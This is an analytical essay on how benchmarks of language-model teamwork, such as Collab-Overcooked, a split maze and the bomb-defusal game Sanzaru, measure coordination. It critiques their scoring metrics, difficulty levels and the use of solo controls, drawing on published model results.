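Suppose Alice fetches the dish before the pumpkin, then prepares and hands over the slices. She performs the same seven actions as in the reference, and the soup is ready two steps later, still well within the limit. But the program matches the pumpkin actions first, so it counts those five and not her earlier trip to the dish dispenser. With D = 5 and m = n = 7, she scores 5/7, or 0.71.

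She should lose some points for the delay. But two extra steps out of 19 are a small loss, and the score treats them like two missing actions. If the annotators had overlooked an equally fast route, a team that took it would lose points for no reason. The problem is worse near the start of a list. If an agent replaces the first reference action with a valid alternative, D stays at zero however well the agent does afterwards.

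A score based on the remaining distance would handle both the dish and the egg. After each action, a program could search for the shortest way to finish from the current state. Fetching the dish early would bring the team closer to a finished soup, but putting an egg on the counter would not. This requires a new search for every state the team reaches, which is easy in a maze but much harder in a kitchen full of objects.

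Measuring distance doesn't remove every problem of this kind, because a program still has to reconstruct what the agents did. In the split maze, agents can describe their moves however they like, so a language model extracts the moves and a program tries many possible coordinate systems. GPT-5 agents sometimes wrote positions as "r1c2", for row 1 and column 2, and the program marked valid solutions as failures because it couldn't interpret this format. In other attempts, two Claude Sonnet 4 agents decided to explore separately. The program graded this as a failure too, although Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions didn't clearly rule it out. They consider such cases rare, though these cases accounted for GPT-5's apparent failures in the standard maze.

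### When checking looks like waste

An action can be sensible even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. In Collab-Overcooked the agents see the whole kitchen without using any actions. In a hypothetical version where Bob could use an action to check a dish before delivering it, the check could save the whole attempt, because a wrong dish disappears once delivered.

Suppose Bob has a 5% chance of having the wrong dish, and checking always reveals the mistake in time for him to correct it without adding further actions. If he checks, he performs his nine reference actions plus one more and scores 0.95. If he doesn't check, he scores 1 when the dish is right and 0.89 when it is wrong, because eight of the nine actions are still correct.

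| | Success rate | Bob's average TES |
|---|---|---|
| Bob checks | 100% | 0.95 |
| Bob doesn't check | 95% | 0.99 |

Checking would improve Bob's TES on average only if the dish were wrong more than 45% of the time, because a ruined delivery lowers his score only about as much as two wasted actions. Training or selecting agents on TES alone would therefore favour careless ones. The distance-based score would penalise the ruined dish more, since the team would have to start again.

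Backtracking in the maze raises a similar issue. When two Claude Opus 4.1 agents reached a dead end, they agreed to go back and try another way. Going back was the right decision by then, and it reduced the remaining distance, but a comparison with the shortest path would count every step back as waste.

### When one agent's mistake counts against both

Responding capability compares Alice's response with the reference rather than with Bob's request, so she gets credit for repairing a bad request. Sun and colleagues judged her response successful when she added the step missing from Bob's request about the pumpkin, and marked both agents wrong when she copied his incomplete request about the eggplant. That seems fair, because Alice could have known the kitchen's rule that food must be put on the board before it is cut.

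But Alice cannot notice some of Bob's mistakes. If he misreads the recipe and asks for a potato instead of a pumpkin, she has no reason to bring the pumpkin. She fetches the potato, her ITES is negative, and the program records a failed response. If six of Bob's ten requests are right and Alice carries out all ten exactly, her responding capability is only 60%.

Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters did better at responding than at initiating, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the models' skill in following instructions. But if the two scores cover the same collaborations, as the formulas imply, following instructions exactly can't explain the difference, because an Alice who did only what each request specified would get the same score as Bob. To score higher, she must have repaired some requests, found the right action in his accompanying message, or acted without being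 asked.

Responding capability also reflects errors that have little to do with the partner. When Alice wrote "dispenser" instead of `ingredient_dispenser`, the researchers counted it as a failure to respond, even though she had understood the request. It would be clearer to report separately how often Alice did what Bob asked, how often she did it in a valid form, and how often she corrected him when he was wrong.

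### When the minimum assumes too much knowledge

Shortest plans are usually computed with full knowledge of the environment. The agents may lack that knowledge, and even a perfect team may need time to get it.

Suppose a pumpkin is in one of three cupboards, each equally likely. Opening a cupboard takes one step, and the rest of the task takes six. A planner that knows the pumpkin's location always finishes in seven steps. A perfect team that doesn't know it is equally likely to find the pumpkin in the first, second or third cupboard it opens, so it needs seven, eight or nine steps, with an average of eight.

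| Time-limit factor | Limit in whole steps | Success rate of a perfect team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 8 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 100% |

With the two tighter limits, some failures are due to bad luck rather than bad coordination. A generous limit corrects this in the success rate, but the extra cupboards would still lower TES. If one agent did all the work, the average TES would be 0.94 even with perfect play.

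Now suppose the partner knows which cupboard to open, and sending a message takes one step. The team always finishes in eight steps. It can't match the planner's seven because the planner doesn't need to send a message.

A better comparison uses two minimums. The first is the length of the shortest plan with full information, here seven steps. The second is the lowest average number of steps for a team that starts with only the information its members have, here eight. If a real team takes ten steps, one of its three extra steps was unavoidable, and the team could have avoided the other two.

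The information-limited minimum is much harder to calculate because the search has to cover policies, not just sequences of actions. A policy specifies what each agent will do after everything it might see or hear. For larger tasks, designers could write a script in which each agent uses only its own observations and messages. The script's average time would be an upper limit on the minimum, since a better script might exist. A scripted team with full information can't provide this limit because it has the same unfair advantage as the planner.

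Collab-Overcooked mostly avoids the problem. The agents have nothing to explore, and because they talk before settling their plans, their conversations apparently use no kitchen time. An ideal pair could therefore match the full-information minimum.

Davidson and colleagues set a limit of 50 turns for the split maze, which left enough room that few failures came from running out. A limit based on the shortest path would have been too low. One message can accept a move and propose the next, so a path of eight moves needs at least nine messages, and a limit of 1.5 times that minimum would have allowed only 13. The agents also have to describe their maps and agree on coordinates, and conversations typically took 20 to 40 messages. The researchers report the number and length of messages separately from the weighted outcome, so a pair doesn't lose points for a long discussion.

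## Complexity levels, and what falling success shows

Success on a coordination benchmark usually falls as the tasks get harder, and what the fall means depends on how the designers made them harder. Sun and colleagues graded the Collab-Overcooked recipes by the minimum number of collaborative actions, the actions Alice must perform because Bob's part of the dish depends on them. In 2025, the best models did well on the shortest recipes and nearly always failed on the longest, while people did well on both. These results suggest a limit on the models' ability to coordinate, though other differences between the levels could also produce them.

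### What the levels count

| Level | Example | Ingredients | Preparations by Alice | Dishes | Cooking stages for Bob | Collaborative actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled Egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Baked Pumpkin Slices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Baked Pumpkin Soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | Sliced Pumpkin and Chickpea Stew | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | Mashed Potato and Pea Patty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
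| 6 | Potato, Carrot and Onion Patty | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The paper prints a full action sequence for only one recipe, Baked Pumpkin Soup. Alice's part of it has seven actions, as the table says it should. The rules of the kitchen provide a check on the other levels. Alice needs two actions to fetch an ingredient and put it on the counter, three more to prepare it (put it in a utensil, cut or blend it, and pick it up again), and two to supply a dish:

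collaborative actions = 2 × ingredients + 3 × preparations + 2 × dishes

This gives the published total at every level except the second, where it gives seven instead of five. The total of five is right if no dish is needed. Bob's prompt lets him take food straight from a utensil when the recipe doesn't call for a dish, so the 1 in the dish column is probably a mistake.

The formula leaves out Bob's cooking, although Sun and colleagues list it among the four kinds of behaviour that determine a recipe's level. The level therefore measures how much work Alice has to do more than how often the agents hand items to each other. If each item crosses the counter once, the number of handovers rises only from one at level 1 to four at level 6.

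The steps between levels are also uneven. The five recipes in a level share one workflow, except that at the first two levels Bob uses the pot for some and the oven for others, so the benchmark's 30 tasks amount to about six. Running each recipe ten times gives 50 attempts per level, enough to estimate success on that workflow to within about 14 percentage points. But these attempts can't show whether a different recipe with nine collaborative actions would be as hard as the stew.

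### The 2025 results

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each pair of agents delivered the dish in time. Both agents in a pair used the same model.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 64 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
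| o1-mini | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Fifty attempts can only give even percentages, so the 6.2 and 2.2 are unexplained.)

Larger models generally did better on short recipes, but none of the ten had a success rate above 6% at levels 5 and 6. The models' ranking also changed with recipe complexity. OpenAI's o1-mini matched Llama 3.1 70B on the simplest recipes, then dropped to 2% when Alice had to prepare an ingredient. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best overall, but it used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and also declined markedly on the harder recipes. The version Sun and colleagues published in November 2025 covers 13 models.

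Five pairs of people also played. They were close to perfect at every level, even with only ten seconds per time step to think and communicate.

These models are now old, and later work with newer ones has mostly used a different kitchen or studied a different question. *Theory of Scene*, for example, used a 2026 model, but in the open kitchen. *Beyond Task Success* uses Collab-Overcooked to examine whether successful teams also coordinate efficiently, with little redundant work and timely responses. It also adds layouts in which either agent can finish alone.

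*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, October 2026) tests current models in a related kitchen. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders. That figure doesn't measure how well two agents work together, because one model controls both players and has to find most of its targets in a picture of the kitchen. The deadlines are also tight. A scripted program that knew the exact location of every station completed only 21% of the orders.

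### More than coordination changes

The fall in success in Collab-Overcooked would be good evidence of a coordination limit if the levels differed only in how much coordination they require, if success fell further than accumulated errors alone would explain, and if people's success didn't fall in the same way.

The levels differ in more than coordination. Sun and colleagues write that recipe length and the minimum number of actions rise along with the frequency of collaboration. A level 6 recipe takes longer to read and carry out than a level 1 recipe and leaves more half-finished ingredients to track, so it would be harder even for a single cook with the whole kitchen.

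Some levels also introduce new operations. Level 2 adds cutting, and level 3 requires using the oven, then the pot, then serving in a dish. At level 4, two ingredients must go in the same pot, and the mashed vegetables at level 5 presumably need the blender. GPT-4o's success rate dropped from 34% at level 4 to 2% at level 5, although Alice's work grows by only three actions. It didn't fall further at level 6, which adds five more actions.

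Part of the reason is that a score of 2% can hardly fall any further. But both of the top levels involve making patties, and the models may have been bad at that for reasons unrelated to the number of collaborative actions. Each level has only one workflow, so the results can't separate the effect of patties from the effect of more collaborative actions.

Much of what makes coordination hard stays the same across levels. Bob always works with the same partner, across the same counter, using the same request format and seeing the same full description of the kitchen. Longer recipes make coordination somewhat harder, because the agents have more requests to exchange and more chances to work in parallel, but other parts of the task get harder too.

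The scores for initiating and responding to collaboration also fall with each level, at a similar rate for all models. But these scores are shares of all the required collaborations, so they also depend on task length. Suppose Bob makes four correct requests and then gets stuck. His initiating score is 4/5, or 80%, at level 2 but 4/17, or 24%, at level 6, although he did equally well up to the point of failure.

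### Would accumulated errors be enough?

A long recipe gives agents more chances to make a mistake, so success would fall even if they were equally reliable at every action. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that each collaborative action has the same independent probability p of going well, and that one bad action ruins the attempt. Here a bad action means one the agents don't recover from in time, since they can correct many of their mistakes. GPT-4o's 94% at level 1, over two actions, implies that

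p² = 0.94, so p ≈ 0.97

The predicted success rate over n actions is pⁿ. The last column gives the value of p that would produce each observed rate.

| Level | Actions | Predicted success | GPT-4o's success | Implied success per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 81% | 68% | 95% |
| 4 | 9 | 76% | 34% | 89% |
| 5 | 12 | 69% | 2% | 72% |
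| 6 | 17 | 59% | 4% | 83% |

The prediction matches the result at level 2 but is far off at higher levels, and chance can't account for this. GPT-4o succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at level 1, so its true success rate there could plausibly be as low as 84%. That rate would lower the prediction for level 4 to 45%, which is not far from the result, but the predictions would still be 35% at level 5 and 22% at level 6. The prediction for level 2 would also drop to 64%, well below GPT-4o's actual result.

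Including Bob's actions makes the prediction even less accurate. Under the kitchen's rules, a level 1 recipe takes seven actions in total and the soup takes 16. The same calculation then predicts 87% success at level 3, while the observed rate is 68%.

The time limit could also explain why a pair that succeeds in 94% of the shortest recipes fails more often in longer ones, but only if the pair slows down later in a recipe. The limit is one and a half times the minimum number of steps, so longer recipes also get more spare time. Suppose a team makes progress in a random 80% of its steps and wastes the others. It would finish an 8-step recipe within 12 steps 93% of the time, and a 40-step recipe within 60 steps more than 99% of the time, because good and bad luck even out over a longer attempt. At 60%, the figures would be 44% and 18%. A proportional limit therefore makes long recipes harder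 only for teams that are usually too slow, and a pair with 94% success in the shortest recipes isn't too slow at the start.

Most of the failures on the hardest recipes don't look like near misses. GPT-4o's average progress completeness at level 5 was 29%. Two agents that each completed 90% of their reference actions, but took 50% more actions than the reference contains, would have scored 73%.

So GPT-4o became less reliable per action as the recipes got longer or more complicated. The calculation doesn't show which kinds of mistakes became more common, or whether they had anything to do with the partner.

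### Losing the place in a recipe

Three follow-up experiments by Sun and colleagues give a better idea of what went wrong. All three used level 3 recipes and examined the first five actions that Bob needs from Alice: pick up the ingredient, put it in a utensil, cut it, pick up the result, and place it on the counter.

In the first experiment, the researchers took kitchen states and the matching memories from earlier attempts. They chose five situations for each of the five actions and ran each situation 20 times, for a total of 500 trials per model. In every trial, Bob was supposed to request a particular action next. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were both good at requesting the first action, but both made more premature and repeated requests with later actions, especially Llama.

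Each trial started from a situation the researchers selected, so mistakes building up in the kitchen from one trial to the next cannot explain the decline. The later requests were harder to get right even when the agents had a suitable starting point.

The original recipe covers all five actions in a single line, so Bob might fail at later actions because he plans them badly. The second experiment replaced that line with a separate step for each action. This helped, but requests for later actions still failed more often than requests for earlier ones.

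In the third experiment, the researchers rearranged the new recipe so that the action they were testing always came first, and the decline largely disappeared. To test the second action, for example, they started the recipe with placing the bell pepper on the chopping board and moved picking it up to fifth.

The partner, the division of equipment and the request format were the same whether an action came first or fifth in the recipe. In either case, Bob had to recognise that only Alice could perform the action and ask her in the right form. He could usually do this when the action came first, so his main difficulty was apparently finding the current step, which can also be hard for a person following a long recipe alone.

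The third experiment is less informative about whether the models can track a sequence. The correct answer was always the first line, so a model that copied the first line would have scored perfectly without tracking how far the cooking had got. Sun and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards the beginning of a sequence, and that models also gradually lose track of context as the actions accumulate.

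If errors become more likely with each successive collaborative action, that could explain much of the fall in success between levels. For example, suppose the chance of an unrecovered error is about 2% for the first action, 4% for the second, 6% for the third, and so on. Multiplying the chances of success gives 94%, 73%, 55%, 38%, 18% and 3% for the six levels. This made-up rule, which includes nothing about partners, gives rates that are too low at levels 2 and 3 and too high at level 5, but it comes close at levels 4 and 6, where a constant error rate was off by 42 and 55 points.

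The experiments cover only part of a level 3 recipe, though, and they test Bob's requests, not Alice's responses. They don't show directly that losing one's place in the recipe caused the collapse at levels 5 and 6. Repeating them with a patty would be a natural next step.

Another experiment in the same paper does suggest that having a partner contributes to the failures. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. Attention to the rules for collaborating tended to be higher in successful requests, while attention to the recipe tended to be higher in failed ones. Sun and colleagues then adjusted the attention weights of two Qwen2.5 models to resemble those in successful cases and regenerated the answers from the same random seeds. Performance improved by 35% to 64% on the cases that had failed and was mostly unchanged on those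 that had succeeded.

This suggests that some failures happen because the model neglects what the prompt says about working with a partner. But the researchers ran the test on levels 1 and 5 to see whether the adjustment would correct mistakes, not whether the neglect gets worse on longer recipes. Neglect may be a better explanation of why the models fail than of why they fail more often at higher levels.

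### What the human results add

The human results show that every level can be completed within the time limit, so the models' success rate didn't have to fall. The results don't show which ability the models lacked. People may be better at coordinating, but they are also good at remembering which stage of a recipe they have reached, and either advantage would keep their scores steady.

The human players may also have had more opportunity to learn. Sun and colleagues attribute their consistency to the general understanding of the procedure they develop while playing. Someone who has made one soup already knows most of the routine for the next, but in the printed examples the agents begin an episode with an empty log of past actions.

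*ParaCook* (2025) tests how well models plan the work of several cooks at three levels of difficulty. People completed every task at all three levels. GPT-5 averaged 65%, and Qwen3-Max completed 7% of the easy tasks and none of the harder ones. The gap between people and models can therefore widen with difficulty in a benchmark that mainly tests efficient scheduling. The comparison would be better evidence about coordination if the same people and models also made the recipes alone.

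### Other ways to raise the difficulty

The cleanest way for a benchmark to raise difficulty is to change one condition and leave the rest of the task alone. DivvyBench, from *Theory of Scene*, does this by making the balls light or heavy. An ideal pair of agents needs eight steps for the heavy balls and four for the light ones, within the same limit. But ordinary agents did much worse with the light balls, so task length and time pressure cannot explain the difference.

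Jiao and colleagues tested their prompt the same way, cutting the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440 while keeping the maps, orders and image type the same. Scores fell for two of the five models and barely changed for the other three. Each model ran only once per map in each condition, but both conditions used the same 20 maps, so differences between kitchens did not affect the comparison.

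Enlarging the task is simpler, but it changes several things at once. Doubling the width and height of the split maze used by Davidson and colleagues would roughly double the distance to the goal and quadruple the number of cells missing from each map. The agents would have to make more moves, exchange more information and keep track of more of it, and any of these could lower their success. GPT-4o's difficulties with the longer puzzles in AsymPuzl could likewise have any of these causes.

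A designer can also reduce the number of valid solutions. Suppose a team has to find a meeting time among 30 possibilities, k of which suit everyone. If it proposes times at random without repeating any, it needs (30 + 1)/(k + 1) proposals on average. That is about five when five times work and 15.5 when only one does. The conversation gets longer even though the number of people and the size of their calendars stay the same. Collab-Overcooked does the opposite, since its top-level recipes have more valid orders than the soup does.

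Some benchmarks don't arrange their tasks on a single scale. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, sort 897 simulated household tasks by the main kind of coordination they require:

- Task allocation means dividing independent jobs, such as putting objects away.
- Sequential ordering means respecting dependencies, such as opening a drawer before filling it.
- Mutual exclusion means sharing something that only one agent can use at a time, such as a knife.
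- Handoff coordination means passing objects through an intermediate place without overfilling it or leaving the next agent waiting.

Each kind has its own score. The ordering score, for example, drops when agents violate a required order, and the handoff score drops when the intermediate surface overflows or an agent waits at an empty one. A Collab-Overcooked level raises ordering and handoff demands together, so it can't show which of them a model is failing to meet.

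Chen and colleagues applied all four scores to GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found correlations between −0.10 and 0.16, which they take as evidence that the scores measure different abilities. The correlations could also be low because scores are nearly always high or vary mostly by chance. But across the 11 models they tested, a good overall result didn't guarantee a good result on every kind of task. Success also fell as teams grew from two to four agents, especially for the weaker open models.

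Sorting tasks into categories doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between them. In DuoCook, for instance, the two groups of maps that add shared equipment or separate workspaces also have different floor plans from the basic group. In AgentWorld, Shu and colleagues found average success rates of 12% on tasks labelled "coordination" and 20% on construction, while survival tasks were the easiest. But coordination and construction also had the fewest tasks of the eight categories, so a few unusually hard ones could have a large effect on their averages.

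Tasks with the same structure may not be equally hard, so their difficulty is worth checking. Shu and colleagues had a language model write a variant of each of their 100 tasks, with different objectives, starting positions and items. Success fell from 45% on the originals to 26% on the variants for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 36% to 21% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 20% to 10% for DeepSeek R1-70B.

### Changing the partner's share without changing the length

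Collab-Overcooked could isolate the number of collaborative actions by moving equipment between the two sides of the kitchen while keeping the recipe the same. For the pumpkin soup, if the chopping board were on Bob's side, Alice would only have to hand over a whole pumpkin and a dish. If the oven were on her side, she would bake the slices before handing them over.

| Kitchen | Alice's actions | Bob's actions | Total | Minimum time |
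|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping board moved to Bob | 4 | 12 | 16 | 19 steps |
| Original | 7 | 9 | 16 | 19 steps |
| Oven moved to Alice | 10 | 6 | 16 | 19 steps |

The three kitchens differ in how much of the work Bob has to get done through Alice, who doesn't have the recipe. The ingredients, recipe, total number of actions and time limit are the same in all three, and the pumpkin and the dish each cross the counter once.

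The published levels lengthen the recipe and increase the work that passes between the agents at the same time, so either change could explain GPT-4o's fall from 94% to 4%. If success fell steadily from the first kitchen to the third, the extra work passing between the agents would be a likely cause. If it fell only when the recipe became longer, the models' problem would be mainly with long sequences.

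## Separating coordination from individual ability

Moving equipment from one side of the kitchen to the other would show whether GPT-4o's failures depend on how much work passes through a partner, but not whether GPT-4o can do the cooking tasks on its own. A 4% success rate could mean that neither agent is good at the task, or that both are good at it but work together badly.

Researchers can distinguish poor coordination from limited individual ability with a solo control, a run in which one agent receives all the team's information and tools. If that agent also fails, the team's failure is weak evidence of poor coordination.

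### What each comparison isolates

A single agent can receive the information whole, such as one complete map, or in the pieces that the team members would get, such as two half-maps. Testing the single agent both ways and also testing the team gives three average scores: W for one agent with the whole, P for one agent with the pieces, and T for the team.

- 100% − W is what the model gets wrong under the best conditions.
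- W − P is the cost of fitting the pieces together, with no partner involved.
- P − T is the cost of dividing the pieces between agents.

In this made-up example, three models have the same team score for different reasons.

| | W | P | T | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 42% | 40% | the task itself |
| Model B | 95% | 44% | 40% | combining information |
| Model C | 95% | 92% | 40% | working with a partner |

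The comparison works only if the lone agent does fairly well. A model that solves 5% of the puzzles alone can't lose more than five points in a team, so a small gap may reflect its low solo score rather than good coordination.

Forced collaboration makes a solo control harder to build, because no agent can finish the task alone. Davidson and colleagues argue that such tasks make it impossible to separate skill at the task from skill at collaborating. A designer could change the rules for the control, for example by giving one cook in Collab-Overcooked the recipe and all the equipment. But this cook wouldn't need to pass anything over the counter, so the pumpkin soup would take 12 actions and 17 time steps instead of 16 and 19. A closer match would be one model that reads the recipe and controls both Alice and Bob. The kitchen and the number of actions and time steps would stay the same, but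 one model would make the decisions instead of two.

### The split maze, alone and in pairs

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, nearly all the leading commercial ones of 2025, in three conditions. One agent saw the complete map in the first condition and both half-maps in the second. In the third, two agents running the same model received one half-map each. Walls filled 30% of each 6×6 maze, and each model made 100 attempts per condition.

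Working alone with the complete map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they had to merge two partial copies of the map on their own, so merging wasn't the main obstacle for most of them. But nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, a drop that Davidson and colleagues call the "collaboration gap".

The table shows how some of the pairs did. The weighted outcome gives credit for getting closer to the goal.

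| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Weighted outcome | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

GPT-5 had almost no gap, even with the grading errors counted against it. Alone, it solved mazes of up to 12×12 perfectly. Its pairs got only slightly worse at 8×8 and 10×10, while the other strong models that Davidson and colleagues tested in pairs got considerably worse. Splitting a maze therefore does not inevitably produce a collaboration gap, although many models of 2025 had one.

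Davidson and colleagues point to especially large drops in distilled models such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are trained to imitate larger models. They suggest that distillation may preserve problem-solving skill better than collaborative skill. The comparison doesn't establish this, because distilled models are also smaller and generally weaker. Size alone doesn't explain the results either, since Grok 3 mini did far better in pairs than the larger Grok 3.

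### One cell with two names

In one printed conversation, two Grok 3 agents were in the top left corner of a maze, with an open cell to their right and a wall below. The agent that spoke first wrote coordinates as (row, column), so it called the open cell (1, 2), while its partner used (column, row) and called the wall (1, 2). The start was (1, 1) and the goal was (5, 5) in both systems, so the agents had no obvious sign that their coordinates differed.

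The partner wrongly reported a wall at (1, 2). The first agent had read the map correctly, but it agreed that they couldn't go right. They decided to move down instead, where the real wall was.

An individual mistake contributed to this failure, although it looks like one of coordination alone. The first agent had told its partner that the cell below was open, even though that cell was hidden on its own map. The partner relied on this when it suggested the move. A reader can therefore learn from a transcript what went wrong without learning how much of the failure to blame on teamwork.

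Davidson and colleagues had language models judge 50 conversations from each of 53 model pairings on whether the agents had agreed on where the start and goal were, shared their maps and tried to merge them. Pairings that did more of this had better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.69. Conversations in which agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 on the weighted outcome, compared with 0.47 when agents planned only locally. Planning ahead made no difference when the agents had done nothing to build a shared picture of the maze.

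These correlations may partly reflect model strength, because stronger models are more likely both to share their maps and to plan well. The researchers adjusted for strength, but only in three broad tiers.

### Relay inference

An experiment gives better evidence that the opening matters. OpenAI's o3 typically began by listing every cell on its map with its row and column, stating which corner it was counting from, and asking about the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini began by saying that it could move right or down and asking what its partner saw nearby, without proposing any coordinates.

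In relay inference, a weaker model replaces a stronger one after the opening turns. Davidson and colleagues had o3 start a maze with GPT-4.1 mini, then replaced o3 with a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini after two, four, six or eight turns. They did the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weaker model, and ran each version at least 100 times. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models.

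At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given away the route. The weak agents had to do the rest of the navigation themselves, which suggests that poor openings had been holding them back. But besides proposing a coordinate system, o3's message turned half of the map into a list of labelled cells, which is map-reading that a weak agent might have got wrong. Testing an opening message that explained only the numbering would show how much of the improvement came from a shared language.

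The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two weak agents and later replacing one with o3. The longer the weak agents had talked before the switch, the less o3 helped. One reason may be that o3 tended to copy its partner's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a step to the right, o3 agreed and planned the next step or two without describing its whole map. But walking into a wall ends the game, so some attempts were presumably already lost when o3 joined late.

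### Sanzaru: three agents with different senses

In the maze, both agents can at least read each other's messages. Sanzaru, the bomb-defusal benchmark by Li and colleagues, takes away part of that too. It has three roles, whose names stand for restrictions in the software:

- Deaf sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but receives no speech.
- Mute has the manual, which explains which wire to cut, but can only gesture.
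- Blind can cut wires, but sees neither colours nor gestures.

Suppose a green light means "cut the red wire", and the red wire is number 3. Deaf tells Mute the colour of the light and the order of the wires. Mute looks up the answer and signals it to Deaf, who tells Blind to cut wire 3. Mute has 42 hand symbols, which have no meaning until the team assigns them one. The team loses if it cuts one wrong wire or runs out of rounds, and the agents don't know how many rounds they have.

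Some codes were much slower than others. One team used one gesture for yes and another for no, and Deaf asked about one wire per round. With five wires, the team ran out of time. Deaf could have identified any one of them in at most three questions by asking about groups of wires. Other teams used a symbol for each wire, usually a hand with the matching number of raised fingers, and one team used Morse code.

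Li and colleagues tested seven models in teams of three copies of the same model. Each model played 216 games. "Thinking" means the model could reason at length before answering.

| Model | Thinking | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | on | 86% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | on | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | on | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | on | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 29% |
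| Qwen 3.8 Flash | off | 20% |

The test didn't include the most capable models available, and the ranking depends heavily on the thinking setting. Qwen 3.8 Flash won 20.4% of its games with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and 59.7% with no cap, which would have moved it from last place to third. Without solo runs at each setting, it isn't clear whether thinking made Qwen a better teammate or just better at the puzzles.

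### GPT-5.6-Luna with and without a team

Li and colleagues ran a solo control for GPT-5.6-Luna only. One agent received the manual, the ability to cut, and everything the three roles could see. It won 90% of the games, while the team won 41% on the same bombs.

Some loss is likely in any team because three agents have more chances to make a mistake than one. If each agent independently failed as often as the lone agent did, all three would do their part 73% of the time (0.9³). This estimate allows generously for individual error, since each team member has only part of the job, but the team's success rate was still 32 points below it.

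The benchmark has seven types of puzzle, which differ in what makes them hard. The table gives Luna's results on the basic versions.

| Puzzle type | What makes it hard | Team | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The answer has to pass through all three agents | 74% | 96% |
| Carving | The clue is a symbol with no name | 44% | 100% |
| Flashing Light | The light changes colour every round | 28% | 100% |
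| Flashback | The agents must count flashes that later disappear from their history | 44% | 44% |
| Shuffle Wires | The wires change places after each cut | 83% | 100% |
| Haystack | Most parts of the bomb are irrelevant and dangerous to touch | 39% | 100% |
| Bait | Text on the bomb contradicts the manual | 33% | 100% |

Without the solo control, the team's 44% score on Flashback could be mistaken for another failure to communicate. The lone agent did no better, and each of its losses came from a miscount. It either cut a wire while the light was still flashing or counted after the early flashes had dropped out of its history. It could have avoided the second problem by writing down a running total each round. Luna's failures on these puzzles are therefore evidence of poor memory management, not poor coordination.

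The evidence that the gap is exactly zero is weaker, because both figures are eight wins out of 18, and a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small. On the harder version of Flashback, the lone agent won three of nine games (33%) and the team won one of nine (11%), a difference of only two games.

### Reading the lost games

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the cause of each loss. Three runs of Claude Opus 5 read all 771 lost games and chose the mistake that caused each loss. A fourth run settled disagreements, and a person checked nearly all of those decisions. The classification attributed about 60% of the losses to communication and about 25% to reasoning. In most of the rest, agents had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation.

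Weak teams mostly failed to agree on a code. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually agreed on one, and 60% of its 30 losses came from reasoning errors. Agents also spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind, even though every prompt listed their teammates' limits. They did this in 19% of the lost games and 11% of the wins, so the mistake often did little harm.

The error categories don't cleanly separate coordination from individual ability. For example, the coders would call it a reasoning error if an agent works out the right wire for the light's current colour when the colour will have changed by the time Blind cuts. This mistake arises only because the work passes between agents. A lone agent can look and cut in the same round, so it never has to account for the change.

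### ALEM: separate rewards in one world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) separates coordination from individual ability within a single game. Its benchmark, ALEM, puts three agents in a survival world where they gather food, mine, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. A game can last 10,000 steps. Some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, earn base reward. Others earn coordination reward. These include mining a block that breaks only if two agents strike it in the same step, and finishing a job within a few steps of a teammate starting it. The benchmark reports each kind of reward as a percentage of its maximum.

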